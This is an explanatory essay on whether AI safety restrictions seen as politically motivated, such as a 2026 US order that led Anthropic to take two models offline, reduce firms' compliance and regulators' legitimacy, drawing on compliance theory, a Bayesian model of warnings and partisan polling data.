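# When AI safety measures are seen as partisan: effects on compliance, evasion and legitimacy

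## What it means for a safety measure to be seen as partisan

Governments have begun to restrict artificial intelligence (AI) systems they consider dangerous, and some of the people and companies affected believe the real motive is political. That belief could make them less willing to obey, lead some of them to disobey in secret, or leave the regulator with less help and information when the next danger arises. It could also change very little, if firms obey because they fear the penalties. These possibilities became a practical concern in June 2026, when an order from the US Commerce Department led the AI company Anthropic to take two of its models offline. Observers disagreed over whether the reason for the order was danger or politics, CyberScoop reported in *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

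A safety measure is a rule, order or formal request that restricts an activity on the grounds that it is dangerous. Examples include pandemic closures and limits on who may use an AI model. People see a safety measure as partisan when they believe officials imposed it to help or hurt a political side. That belief may be true or false, and members of either party can hold it. For example, Republicans may hold it about a Democratic governor's mask rule, and Democrats about a Republican administration's order to an AI company.

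### Disagreement, favouritism and suspicion

Researchers use "politicization" in several senses. *Effects of politicized media coverage*, a study of the HPV vaccine and COVID-19, notes that some mean public controversy and others mean the exploitation of scientific uncertainty. For safety measures, it helps to distinguish between parties disagreeing about whether a policy is good, officials favouring their friends or punishing their critics, and people believing that officials do so.

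Party disagreement over a safety measure, favouritism in applying it, and suspicion of favouritism can each occur without the other two. Suppose a state safety office orders a company to withdraw a chatbot that gives medical advice. In one case, the two main parties disagree about whether such chatbots need licences at all, but the office applies the same published test to every company and nobody doubts its honesty. In a second, both parties want licences, but an aide to the governor quietly tells the office to fail the company because its founder funds the opposition. Nobody finds out, so there is favouritism without disagreement or suspicion. In a third, both parties want licences and the office fails the chatbot because it missed heart attacks in testing. But the test results are confidential and the founder funds the opposition, so half the state wrongly believes the order is revenge.

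Real people and groups make the same distinction, accepting that the government may need power to restrict AI models while questioning its use or asking for safeguards. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that limits on exporting advanced models may sometimes be warranted, but he questioned whether "objective national security concerns" explained the June order. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, accepted in its statement *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic’s Latest AI Model* that the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations, and asked for insulation from "impulse and political favoritism". A few days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a blocking power with safeguards against favouritism, in a passage quoted in SE Gyges's *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* (2026).

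Researchers have measured disagreement, favouritism and suspicion separately, with quite different tools. On disagreement about AI, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 US state legislators in 2021 and 2022 and studied laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad agreement between the parties in those early years, and they describe four triggers that can end it: rival definitions of the problem, the policy tools on offer, the groups that take part, and the policy area in which the issue lands. A bill about police use of AI, for instance, arrives in a field where the parties already have fixed positions. No trigger on the list requires anybody to act in bad faith. (About 2% of the legislators invited took part, so the survey figures are a rough guide.)

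Favouritism can exist whether or not anyone suspects it, so testing for it requires records of decisions. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines 7,015 applications from importers who wanted relief from the first Trump administration's tariffs on Chinese goods. Officials approved 14.6% of them. A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's past contributions to Republicans raised the chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points, and the same increase in contributions to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points. Applications that met the official criteria were also more likely to succeed. In a separate programme for steel and aluminium tariffs, which the Commerce Department ran under an inspector general's oversight, contributions had no relation to approval. Because firms choose whom to fund, the finding depends on statistical controls for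 industry, state and jobs, but it is still strong evidence that officials in one programme treated Republican and Democratic donors differently.

In *Politicization Undermines Trust in Institutions, Even Among the Ideologically Aligned Public*, Clark, Isch and colleagues (2023) asked Americans how liberal or conservative the people in 40 institutions are and, separately, how far political values influence each institution's work. Average trust was much lower in institutions whose work was seen as more politically influenced (a correlation of −0.76), but it had no significant relation to ideological slant. Respondents did trust institutions more when the slant matched their own views, but they mostly trusted even these institutions less when they thought politics shaped the work. In an experiment with an invented park rangers' association, 72.5% of Trump supporters voted to give it a $100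 donation when it stayed out of politics, compared with 54.1% when it endorsed Trump.

This makes it plausible that a perceived partisan motive damages a regulator's standing even among voters on its own side. How much is unclear, because believing that political values influence an agency's work is weaker than believing that the agency set out to hurt somebody, and few regulators do anything as openly partisan as endorsing a candidate.

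Confusing disagreement with suspicion leads people to misread evidence. Suppose Republican counties follow a Democratic governor's health order less closely than Democratic counties do. Residents of the Republican counties may think the governor wants to harm them. Or they may think the risk is small or the order won't help, without doubting anyone's sincerity. Either explanation could produce the same gap in behaviour.

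### Compliance, evasion, legitimacy and capacity

Compliance means doing what a measure requires, for whatever reason, and does not imply approval. Anthropic took its models offline on the day it received the June order and said in the same statement that the government's action was not transparent or fair, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Evasion is hidden non-compliance, such as continuing to serve barred customers through a shell firm. A company is not evading if it refuses openly, goes to court, or lawfully changes its product so that the rule no longer applies.

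Compliance and evasion are both harder to measure than to define. Van Rooij and Sokol point out in *Compliance as the Interaction between Rules and Behavior* that people who break the law mostly do not want to tell researchers about it, and that enforcement records are ambiguous because a rise in recorded violations may reflect more violations or better inspectors. Parker's *Book Review* (2022) of the collection *Measuring Compliance* repeats the editors' term "dark figure" for non-compliance that goes unseen, which includes almost all evasion. Researchers can sometimes estimate the dark figure from audits of randomly chosen cases or from automatic monitoring of, say, factory emissions, but a low count of detected evasion is weak evidence that evasion is rare.

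Legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to decide and that people ought to obey it even when they disagree. Surveys measure it by asking about people's sense of obligation to obey and their trust and confidence in the authorities, which Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, treat as its two components. The political scientist Margaret Levi (2019) argues that good services and fair procedures are not always enough, because people also need to accept the justification for what the government does. Someone who believes that "safety" is a pretext has rejected that justification, and might do so even if the agency followed every procedural step.

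Legitimacy is much easier to ask about than compliance, but it is not a safe substitute, because it is unsettled how reliably willingness to obey leads to actual obedience. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, distinguish the two and propose that the first leads to the second. *Research on police legitimacy*, a review of one of the most studied areas, calls the evidence linking attitudes to behaviour weak, and *From Judgment to Action* (2026) notes that legitimacy research has mostly assumed that people act on their judgments. Work on AI has the same gap. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) argues that citizens who trust the regulator are more likely to follow AI policies as intended, but the hypotheses it draws from this concern support for regulation rather than compliance.

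People may also distrust an AI order because they distrust the federal government in general, rather than because they see the order as partisan. In September 2025, only about 17% of Americans said they trusted the federal government to do what is right most or all of the time, according to a Pew figure cited in WashU's *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks*.

Regulatory capacity consists of the legal powers, staff, money, information and cooperation that a regulator can draw on in the future. Anyone can look up budgets, headcounts and changes in the law, but cooperation is harder to track because nobody counts the warnings that a company's engineers decided not to pass on.

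### Whose reactions matter

Unlike a mask rule, which applies to everyone, an order to an AI developer requires nothing of most people, so the public's reaction has its effect mainly through elections and through what legislators think voters will tolerate. The firms under the order have far more options. They can comply, negotiate, sue, lobby to change the law, or evade, and can do several of these at once. Their rivals' reactions also matter, since a rival may welcome the restriction or have asked for it.

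A firm's staff and customers can react differently from the firm. Staff can leak or resign, and customers can switch suppliers. The June order barred foreign nationals from the models, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States (Mayer Brown, 2026), so it excluded some of the people who had to implement it. Dozens of cybersecurity specialists signed an open letter against the order. When the restriction ended, AI founders and government technology advisers were already arguing that it would have lasting effects (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic lifts export curbs as AI sovereignty fears grow*).

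Courts decide whether a measure stands, and may have to decide whether the official reason is a pretext. In the June case, that reason was the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Later governments inherit the powers and precedents a measure creates, and can repeal them or use them against the other side's friends. Allied states have no vote and usually no standing in court, but they choose whose technology to rely on and whose safety rules to copy. The European Union was offered access to one of the two models in early June after weeks of negotiation, but lost that offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

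### Why AI may differ from the comparison cases

Much of what researchers know about suspicion and obedience comes from millions of taxpayers, patients and ordinary citizens, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. An average over a million taxpayers may predict little about five firms that have large legal departments and deal directly with officials. Having so few firms also adds to suspicion, because an order to one firm out of five is hard to tell from targeting. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) links the speculation about the June order to the fact that the government had acted against one developer and had published neither the order nor its reasons.

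Outsiders can see a company's public releases much more easily than its internal use of a model. A firm that defied a ban on release would be caught within hours, so compliance would probably be high whatever the firm thought of the motive behind the ban. But a developer can run a model for its own research without any customer noticing, and enforcing a rule about which employees may use it depends largely on the company's own access records. If suspicion about motives leads to evasion in AI, it is more likely to happen in internal use, where researchers are also least likely to find it.

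Regulators depend on firms to tell them about dangers. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* recounts that officials acted in June after an Amazon researcher found a way around one model's safeguards and Amazon's chief executive passed the finding on. A company could therefore obey every order and still do a distrusted regulator serious harm by volunteering nothing. Tax research has a partial parallel in self-reported income, but a tax authority knows what income is, while an AI regulator may need the developer's help to learn what there is to report.

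Party positions on AI are also newer than those on taxes or vaccines. Where voters have not yet learned their party's position, the perception that a safety measure has a partisan motive might take hold more easily or fade faster, but there is not enough data to tell which.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Whether a survey measures perceived partisanship depends on its wording. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a poll by a technology policy think tank, found that half of those who knew of an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the US government called penalizing the company overreach, while 35% called it necessary for national security. But a respondent can think the government went too far without thinking it acted for partisan reasons, and the question did not distinguish between these views.

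Experiments can establish cause because the researcher decides at random who hears that a party backs a measure. But they are artificial, and sometimes the treatment has little effect. When Clark and colleagues tried to make well-known professional bodies look more or less political, opinions barely changed, though they got a clear effect with the rangers' association, which nobody had heard of. Tax returns and pandemic movement data show what very large numbers of people did when real money or health was at stake, but researchers have to infer why people did it.

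Antitrust and export cases come closest to AI in that they involve large firms, named officials and an open accusation of political motive. But there are few such cases, and we know about them because somebody contested them. Much of the record comes from parties with an interest in how it reads. The statistical method that Fotak and colleagues used on tariff exemptions needs thousands of similar decisions, which AI regulation will not produce soon.

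The AI cases of 2026 are the only direct evidence, and they are very recent. According to DW, the June order lasted about three weeks. That is enough time to see whether a company complies in public, but not to learn much about evasion or what the regulator will be able to do next time.

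## Theories of why people and firms comply

Anthropic obeyed the June order on the day it arrived while calling it unfair. A company that cared only about penalties would have done the same. Suspicion of the government's motives would matter to such a company only if it changed the penalties the company expected. Other theories hold that people also obey because they think an authority has the right to decide. If those theories are correct, suspicion can weaken compliance even when the penalties stay the same.

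### Deterrence

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, set out the economic theory of deterrence. On this view, breaking the law is a gamble that people take when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. Suppose someone with wealth W could gain g from an offence, and would pay a penalty F with probability p. They offend if

p × U(W − F) + (1 − p) × U(W + g) > U(W)

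where U(x) is the satisfaction they get from having x. For people who care only about average gains, and who keep what they gained even if they pay the penalty, the condition is simply g > pF. A government can therefore get the same deterrence from a few inspections and heavy fines as from many inspections and light ones. (People who enjoy risk are an exception, because they respond more to the chance of detection than to the size of the fine.)

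In 1972, Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo modelled tax evasion as a bet against being audited. Their model predicts less evasion as audits and penalties increase. Cullen, Turner and Washington (2018) report in *Political Alignment, Attitudes Toward Government and Tax Evasion* that the evidence generally supports this prediction. But the model underestimates compliance. Cullen and colleagues cite a calibration for the United States that predicts a compliance rate of only 14%, even if taxpayers are very cautious. The actual rate is 37% for the income that is hardest to check, such as a sole trader's earnings. Some of the gap may come from a sense of duty, and some from people overestimating the chance of an audit.

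### Legitimacy and fair procedure

The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people who accept an authority's right to decide often obey it even when they are unlikely to be caught. He says they judge that right mainly by how the authority treats them and reaches its decisions, and less by whether the decision goes their way. *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior* (Rorie, Simpson and colleagues, 2018) lists the elements of fair procedure in Tyler's theory: a chance to tell one's side, consistent treatment, impartiality, accuracy, a way to correct mistakes, and respect.

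A measure that seems politically motivated appears to violate impartiality, and usually consistency, but it may still meet the other criteria for a fair procedure. A company may get a polite hearing, an accurate technical review and a right of appeal, and still believe that officials targeted it because of its politics.

In Levi and colleagues' model, citizens' judgments of their leaders' motives affect how much they trust the government, while their judgments of procedure directly affect their sense of obligation. They suggest that unfair procedure could even outweigh the credit a government earns by performing well. They tested parts of the model on a 2005 survey of 23,151 people in 18 African countries and found that people who thought the government fair and trustworthy were more willing to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department. The survey did not measure whether respondents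 actually paid their taxes.

### Quasi-voluntary compliance

People can obey out of both fear and obligation. Levi calls compliance quasi-voluntary when people choose to obey because they have confidence in the government and feel obligated, although the law could compel them. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi (2019) argues that people who consider a government both untrustworthy and illegitimate obey only under coercion. People who consider it trustworthy obey if they believe it will make others obey too. If they also consider it legitimate, they obey even without that assurance.

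These people may all behave identically, so a high compliance rate does not show how much compliance depends on coercion. The difference becomes clear when the government asks for a large sacrifice. During the world wars, English-speaking Canadians volunteered for the army in large numbers while French-speaking Canadians resisted. Levi attributes the resistance partly to broken promises about bilingual education. French-speaking Canadians also believed the constitution allowed conscription only if an enemy invaded Canada, so they rejected the government's justification for it.

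Assurance that others will also comply probably matters a great deal to firms. A developer may think a safety rule is reasonable but still be unwilling to bear its cost if a rival with better political connections gets an exemption.

### A rule that combines the theories

A simple rule can combine these theories. A firm complies if

pF + L ≥ c

where p is the chance of detection, F the penalty, L the weight the firm gives to legitimacy, and c the cost of complying. F, L and c are all in the same unit, say millions of dollars, so L is the largest cost the firm would bear to obey the rule if there were no penalty at all. A company has no conscience of its own. Its L comes from managers who feel an obligation to obey, staff who would object to cheating, and anyone else inside the firm whose view of the rule affects what it does.

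Suppose that c = 10, p = 0.2 and F = 30, so the expected penalty is 6. With L = 5, the total is 11, which exceeds c, and the firm complies. If its managers come to believe that the rule is partisan and L falls to 2, the total drops to 8 and the firm stops complying. To restore compliance through detection alone, the regulator has to raise p to (10 − 2)/30, or about 0.27. That means detecting violations a third more often, which fits the argument of Levi and colleagues that governments without legitimacy have to spend more on monitoring.

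The same loss of legitimacy would not change the firm's behaviour if violations were easy to detect. With p = 0.9, the expected penalty is 27, and the firm complies whether L is 5 or 2. The loss also makes no difference when detection is very unlikely. With p = 0.05, the expected penalty is 1.5, and the firm evades in both cases. The fall in L changes this firm's behaviour only if p is between about 0.17 and 0.27. Because costs vary within an industry, a general loss of trust should lead only the firms near their threshold to start evading.

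Suspicion can also weaken deterrence. A penalty gives a firm a reason to obey only if obeying makes the penalty less likely. Suppose the managers expect a hostile regulator to find an excuse to fine them 30 with probability 0.1 even if they obey. Obeying then reduces their expected penalty only from 6 to 3, and even with L = 5 the firm has too little reason to comply. But hostility could also strengthen deterrence, because a firm that expects officials to inspect it more closely than its rivals has a stronger reason to be careful.

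Adding fear to legitimacy as though they were independent is a simplification. In a book on tax and the rule of law in Latin America, Marcelo Bergman argues that deterrence works best when citizens already have other reasons to comply, such as beliefs about fairness and about what other citizens do. More inspections may also reduce L if the firm sees them as harassment, in which case the regulator would need a p above 0.27.

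### How suspicion weakens a warning

A restriction is also a warning, and how seriously people should take it depends on how often the regulator restricts models that are safe. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a restricted model is dangerous:

P(dangerous | restricted) = P(restricted | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(restricted)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a regulator restricts 90 of those 100. If the regulator is neutral, it also mistakenly restricts 45 (5%) of the 900 safe models, so 90 of the 135 restricted models (67%) are dangerous. That percentage changes a lot if the regulator restricts more of a developer's safe models out of hostility, or fewer out of friendliness.

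| Regulator's attitude to the developer | Share of safe models restricted | Safe models restricted | Dangerous models restricted | Chance that a restricted model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | 45 | 90 | 67% |
| Hostile | 50% | 450 | 90 | 17% |
| Friendly | 1% | 9 | 90 | 91% |

All three regulators are equally good at catching dangerous models. People who agree on every technical question can therefore rationally disagree sharply about the same order, because they have different opinions of the regulator. An order against a political ally is the most convincing. However, a regulator that went easy on its allies would probably also miss more of their dangerous models, so its decision to leave a model alone would be less reassuring.

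People are rarely certain about a regulator's motives. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the regulator is hostile and an 80% chance that it is neutral. A restriction then implies a 42% chance that the model is dangerous, compared with 67% if the regulator were known to be neutral. Because hostile regulators restrict many more models, the observer should also raise the estimated chance that this regulator is hostile from 20% to 50%. A single restriction can therefore increase both concern about the model and suspicion of the regulator. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (Alam and Rai, 2025) describes psychological theories of punishment with this structure, in which observers infer both how wrong an act was and what the punisher's motives are.

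A weaker warning matters most for those the order does not cover. A rival developer that hears about a restriction has to decide whether to check its own models for the same flaw, and it has much less reason to do so at 17% than at 67%.

### Party cues, reactance and solution aversion

Almost nobody knows how often a regulator is wrong, so many people rely on party cues, judging a measure by which party or politician backs it. Someone who hears that a governor from the other party ordered a restriction may take that as a sign of hostility. This shortcut can be reasonable for people with little time, but it can also lead them to ignore good evidence about the danger. Experiments can measure how much party cues affect opinion by changing the named backer.

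Reactance, an idea the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1966, is resistance to a rule because it limits one's freedom. People can feel it even when they consider the official giving the order sincere. In the compliance rule, reactance can make L negative. A firm with L = −2 would need a detection rate of 0.4 before it complied, twice the original rate. Harsher penalties may also fail if they provoke more resistance. Raising F from 30 to 40 would be just enough to make the firm with L = 2 comply, but not if the increase annoyed its managers and reduced L to 1.

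Rorie and colleagues found hints of such defiance among company professionals. They gave US environmental managers and specialists invented scenarios in which a manager breaks a pollution rule, varied the details at random, and asked how likely respondents would be to do the same. Respondents were more willing to ignore a regulator's compliance order if the company in the scenario had fired someone for similar conduct. They were also somewhat more willing to discharge toxins if the company had to publish information about its pollution. Both findings could easily be chance, because they come from subsamples of about 200 answers and many other details in the scenarios had no effect.

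Solution aversion, a term Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay introduced in 2014, means doubting a problem because one dislikes the proposed remedy. In their experiments, Republicans were more willing to accept a scientific forecast of global warming when the remedy relied on the free market than when it relied on regulation. Supporters of gun control similarly played down the danger of violent break-ins when the remedy was looser gun laws. An AI developer or voter who strongly opposes licensing might likewise come to think that few models are dangerous.

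In the Bayesian example, solution aversion lowers the starting estimate of danger. If a person thinks only 2% of models are dangerous, a restriction from even a neutral regulator implies only a 27% chance that the restricted model is dangerous. Low concern after an order may therefore come from distrust of the regulator or from dislike of the remedy, and researchers cannot tell which if they ask only whether people believe the warning.

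### How strong is the case for fair procedure?

If fair procedure increases legitimacy, and legitimacy increases compliance, a regulator can reduce the damage from suspicion by behaving visibly fairly. Researchers have studied this claim mostly in policing, where surveys consistently find that people who think the police treat them fairly also see the police as more legitimate, and usually report obeying the law more. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in volume 13 of the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* (2017) that nobody had shown these associations to be causal. People who already respect the police may interpret the same treatment more generously, and people who obey the law may have more pleasant encounters with officers.

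Tyler, replying in the same volume, accepted that little policing research covered the whole causal chain, but argued that large literatures in social psychology and management made the theory plausible enough to act on. He also pointed to other benefits of legitimacy, such as public cooperation in fighting crime. Nagin and Telep answered that the remaining disagreement was about how frankly to tell policymakers that the evidence was weak.

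Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, took the criticism further, arguing that people's views of authority build up over a lifetime from family, community and history, so one or two respectful encounters are unlikely to change them much. They especially doubt that fair treatment would reduce violent and property crime, because the laws against those crimes already have lasting legitimacy. Neither argument fully applies to AI companies. A developer may deal with the same few officials many times a year, so those encounters make up much of what it knows about the regulator. A rule about who may use a new model also lacks long-standing moral support, so the regulator's conduct can affect compliance more.

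The best field experiment gives the theory mixed support. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, randomly assigned 120 high-crime streets in three US cities to officers with five days of training in fair treatment or to officers with only standard preparation. The trained officers behaved more fairly and made many fewer arrests, and recorded crime fell by 14% relative to the other streets. Residents were less likely to think the police harassed people, but their ratings of the police's fairness and legitimacy did not differ significantly. If the training reduced crime, it may have done so without making the police seem more legitimate, although the surveys averaged only about seven households per street and could have missed a modest change.

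Other randomised work is more favourable to Tyler. In a thesis that draws on a Scottish trial and several online experiments, Posch concludes that the causal evidence supports a central role for procedural justice. In *‘I can see that it’s bad for them’*, an experiment with about 300 people, those who read about fair police treatment rated the police as more legitimate than those who read about unfair treatment (3.28 against 2.80). Fair procedure probably affects legitimacy, at least when people have few other facts to go on, but the link from legitimacy to obedience is weaker.

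In one of Alam and Rai's experiments, 608 people read about a police force that punished a protester. The researchers varied whether the force had a reputation for fairness and whether most people would support the protester's cause. A fair reputation raised the force's legitimacy from 3.48 to 4.10 on a seven-point scale but had no effect on participants' stated willingness to obey. Punishing a protester whose cause was popular reduced both. Alam and Rai's statistical model attributes the loss of willingness to the loss of legitimacy, with willingness falling by about half a point for each point of legitimacy lost. At that rate, the fair reputation should have raised willingness by about 0.3 points, but it did not. Legitimacy ratings may partly reflect whether people approve of a decision, rather than a belief that leads them to obey.

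Politics makes this problem worse. In *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Palace, Madan and colleagues (2026) asked 1,262 Americans in mid-2020 to rate whichever authority they held responsible for the pandemic response. Ratings of fair procedure and fair outcomes had a correlation of 0.95, and respondents seemed to be giving a single verdict on the politician or government. The sample was unusually educated and had few Republicans relative to Democrats. Still, the result suggests that when people call a safety measure unfair, they may be expressing their politics rather than something they noticed about the procedure.

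Tyler's theory faces a harder test when people reject the law itself, as a developer might reject any licensing of AI models. In *Nurturing regulatory compliance*, Murphy, Tyler and Curtis (2009) used surveys about taxation, social security and policing, and found that fair treatment mattered more for compliance among people who questioned the law than among those who accepted it. In *Turning defiance into compliance with procedural justice*, Murphy (2016) followed tax offenders and people who had recently dealt with the police, and again found that fair treatment can promote self-reported compliance. This is encouraging for regulators, because the people most likely to resist would also respond best to fairness.

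Research on moral conviction suggests the opposite. Alam and Rai describe a national survey experiment about abortion in which giving people a say made a Supreme Court decision seem more legitimate only to those with weak moral convictions on the issue. The two sets of findings may be compatible, since someone can think a tax rule is badly designed without thinking it immoral. A company that objects to a safety measure for cost or engineering reasons may therefore respond to fair treatment, while staff who think the measure is morally wrong may not.

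The evidence is thinner for companies. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996) note that qualitative studies of business regulation describe many managers whose sense of unfair treatment undermined their firm's commitment to comply. The survey by Rorie and colleagues found much less support for this. Respondents' beliefs about legitimacy and procedure were related to whether they would ignore a compliance order, but not to whether they would discharge toxins or mislabel hazardous waste. Only about 12% of the people invited took part, and the questions were about how regulators ought to behave in general, not how any regulator had treated the respondent.

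Even if procedural justice were proven to increase compliance, its use would still raise ethical questions. *The limits of procedural justice* argues that tactics which help the police gain compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as measurement. A regulator with partisan motives might gain more compliance than it deserves by treating people politely.

### Predictions that evidence can check

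Under the compliance rule, suspicion should affect hidden conduct, such as a developer's internal use of a model, more than visible conduct. Cullen and colleagues found this pattern in tax returns, where alignment with the president affected the reporting of hard-to-check income but not of income that third parties report. The company survey fits less well, because legitimacy mattered only for ignoring a compliance order, which is easier to detect than secretly discharging toxins. Rorie and colleagues suggest that legitimacy matters more when a company is already in direct contact with a regulator. If so, suspicion might affect hidden violations only in firms that deal with the regulator often, as the largest AI developers do.

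Voluntary help should be easier to lose than obedience. When the law does not require a company to report a flaw, there is no penalty for silence, so the rule reduces to L ≥ c. The firm in the worked example would volunteer information that cost it 4 if L were 5, but not if L were 2, however heavy the fines for other violations.

If partisan suspicion causes noncompliance, people who distrusted safety measures under one president should cooperate more under a president of their own party, and supporters of the other party should cooperate less. A general distrust of government would not reverse in this way. Restrictions on a government's allies should also convince more people that the measures are impartial than restrictions on its critics would, and news that a well-connected rival has won an exemption should reduce compliance even among firms that accept the rule.

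Researchers can separate the psychological explanations experimentally by changing one part of a measure at a time. If distrust of the regulator is the problem, people should take the warning more seriously when it comes from a body they trust. If solution aversion is the problem, people should be more willing to believe in the danger when offered a different remedy, even if the same regulator proposes it. Reactance should depend on how much freedom the measure removes, so people should resist a narrower or shorter restriction less, whoever imposes it.

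## Opinion surveys on AI safety measures

If Americans object to AI restrictions mainly because they distrust the politicians behind them, Democrats and Republicans should agree about restrictions in general but disagree about the people who impose them. Polls from 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this pattern. The main exception is a June 2026 survey taken just after the government, under a Republican president, had restricted a company. More Democrats trusted the government than trusted the company.

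### Agreement about measures

In June 2026, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11, just before the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found the parties about as close on testing, outside review and letting the government block releases. The polling company began its survey of 1,690 adults on June 18, while the order was in force.

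| Measure | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review of the most powerful systems | 91% | 87% | Verasight |
| Public disclosure of safety-test results | 90% | 88% | Verasight |
| Guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | AI Policy Institute |
| Government power to block a risky system | 83% | 80% | Verasight |
| Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% | AI Policy Institute |
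| Mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | AI Policy Institute |
| Government national-security testing | 56% | 65% | AI Policy Institute |
| Export controls on AI | 61% | 72% | AI Policy Institute |

The largest party gap in the institute's survey was 11 points, on export controls, with Republicans more supportive. Time describes the institute as a nonprofit that advocates more caution about AI. But Verasight paid for its own survey and found even higher support, so the sponsor probably does not explain the agreement.

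AI regulation also seems to divide the parties less than regulation in general. *National AI Toplines* (2025), a November 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters by the advocacy group Demand Progress, asked what worried people more about regulating AI, and then asked the same about regulating business. The parties were 9 points apart on AI and 34 points apart on business.

Many of these opinions are probably weak, since respondents give up nothing by supporting a hypothetical rule. Verasight's question about disclosing test results offered no neutral answer, so everyone had to take a side. When the same survey asked about the government's dispute with Anthropic and let respondents say they were not familiar enough with it to have an opinion, 56% did so, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). Support also depends on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's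 survey, 57% would ban local data centres if the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would if the alternative was data centres with safety rules.

Verasight asked whether the government should be able to block a system "if it is found to pose a risk", but did not specify who would make that finding, which is the hardest part of a real dispute. Members of either party could therefore support this power and still distrust how a president of the other party uses it.

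People can still support regulation after hearing an objection to it. In a University of Maryland survey, CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favoured five proposals then before Congress.

The parties move further apart when a question brings in foreign rivals or partners. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 poll in which most voters would accept stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed than Democrats, but more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) describes a Politico poll in which Trump's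 voters were especially likely to prioritise staying ahead of other countries.

In a Fox News poll from May 2026, agreement between Democrats and Republicans depended on the subject of the question. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans said regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. But six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Gallup found a similar divide in 2025, when 58% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans favoured developing AI with a large group of allies.

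### Disagreement about who should decide

The widest party gap in these polls is over a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which began because the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* reports an online survey of 1,541 registered voters from March 8 to 12, 2026. The pollsters told respondents that Anthropic limited military uses to prevent misuse, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought AI companies had a duty to support national defence without conditions. Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4%, and Republicans with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Change Research's summary says support for Anthropic holds "across party lines", which is wrong about Republicans.

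The gap had been much smaller two weeks earlier. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for ITIF on February 25, before the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Among people who had heard of the dispute, 57% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said penalizing the company was government overreach, while 44% of Republicans said it was necessary for national security.

The two polls' results may differ because Change Research named Hegseth, described the dispute to all respondents, and asked its questions after the Pentagon had acted. A politician's name can affect answers even when the proposal stays the same. In Verasight's June survey, Republican support for a plan to give the public half of AI companies' stock was 59% when the question named no sponsor and 48% when it named Senator Bernie Sanders.

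Other answers in the ITIF survey suggest that party matters more as a question gets closer to the administration's own conflict. Most Democrats (73%) and Republicans (65%) agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government disagrees, a gap of 8 points. The gap grew to 15 points when respondents chose between letting companies set limits and giving the military full access, with 58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans favouring company limits. It reached 26 points on using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply, which 28% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported.

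Loyalty to the administration could explain this pattern, but Republicans may also give more weight to military needs. Some respondents to Change Research's survey had a reason that did not depend on party. They thought a company that signs a defence contract should not tell the military how to use what the military buys.

Republicans and Democrats do not seem to disagree much about Anthropic itself. Its reputation scores with the two parties were only 1 point apart in the 2026 Axios Harris poll, according to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems*. The answers in March may therefore have reflected opinions of Hegseth and the military more than opinions of the company.

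Verasight's June survey is the best evidence that a political dispute does not always divide people by party. Verasight asked respondents whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether the model was safe. The government led by 30% to 14%, and 56% had no opinion. Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%. Verasight reports that the administration's outspoken role did not seem to deter Democrats from trusting the government more than Anthropic. Asked who should generally have the final say in safety disputes, 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans chose the government.

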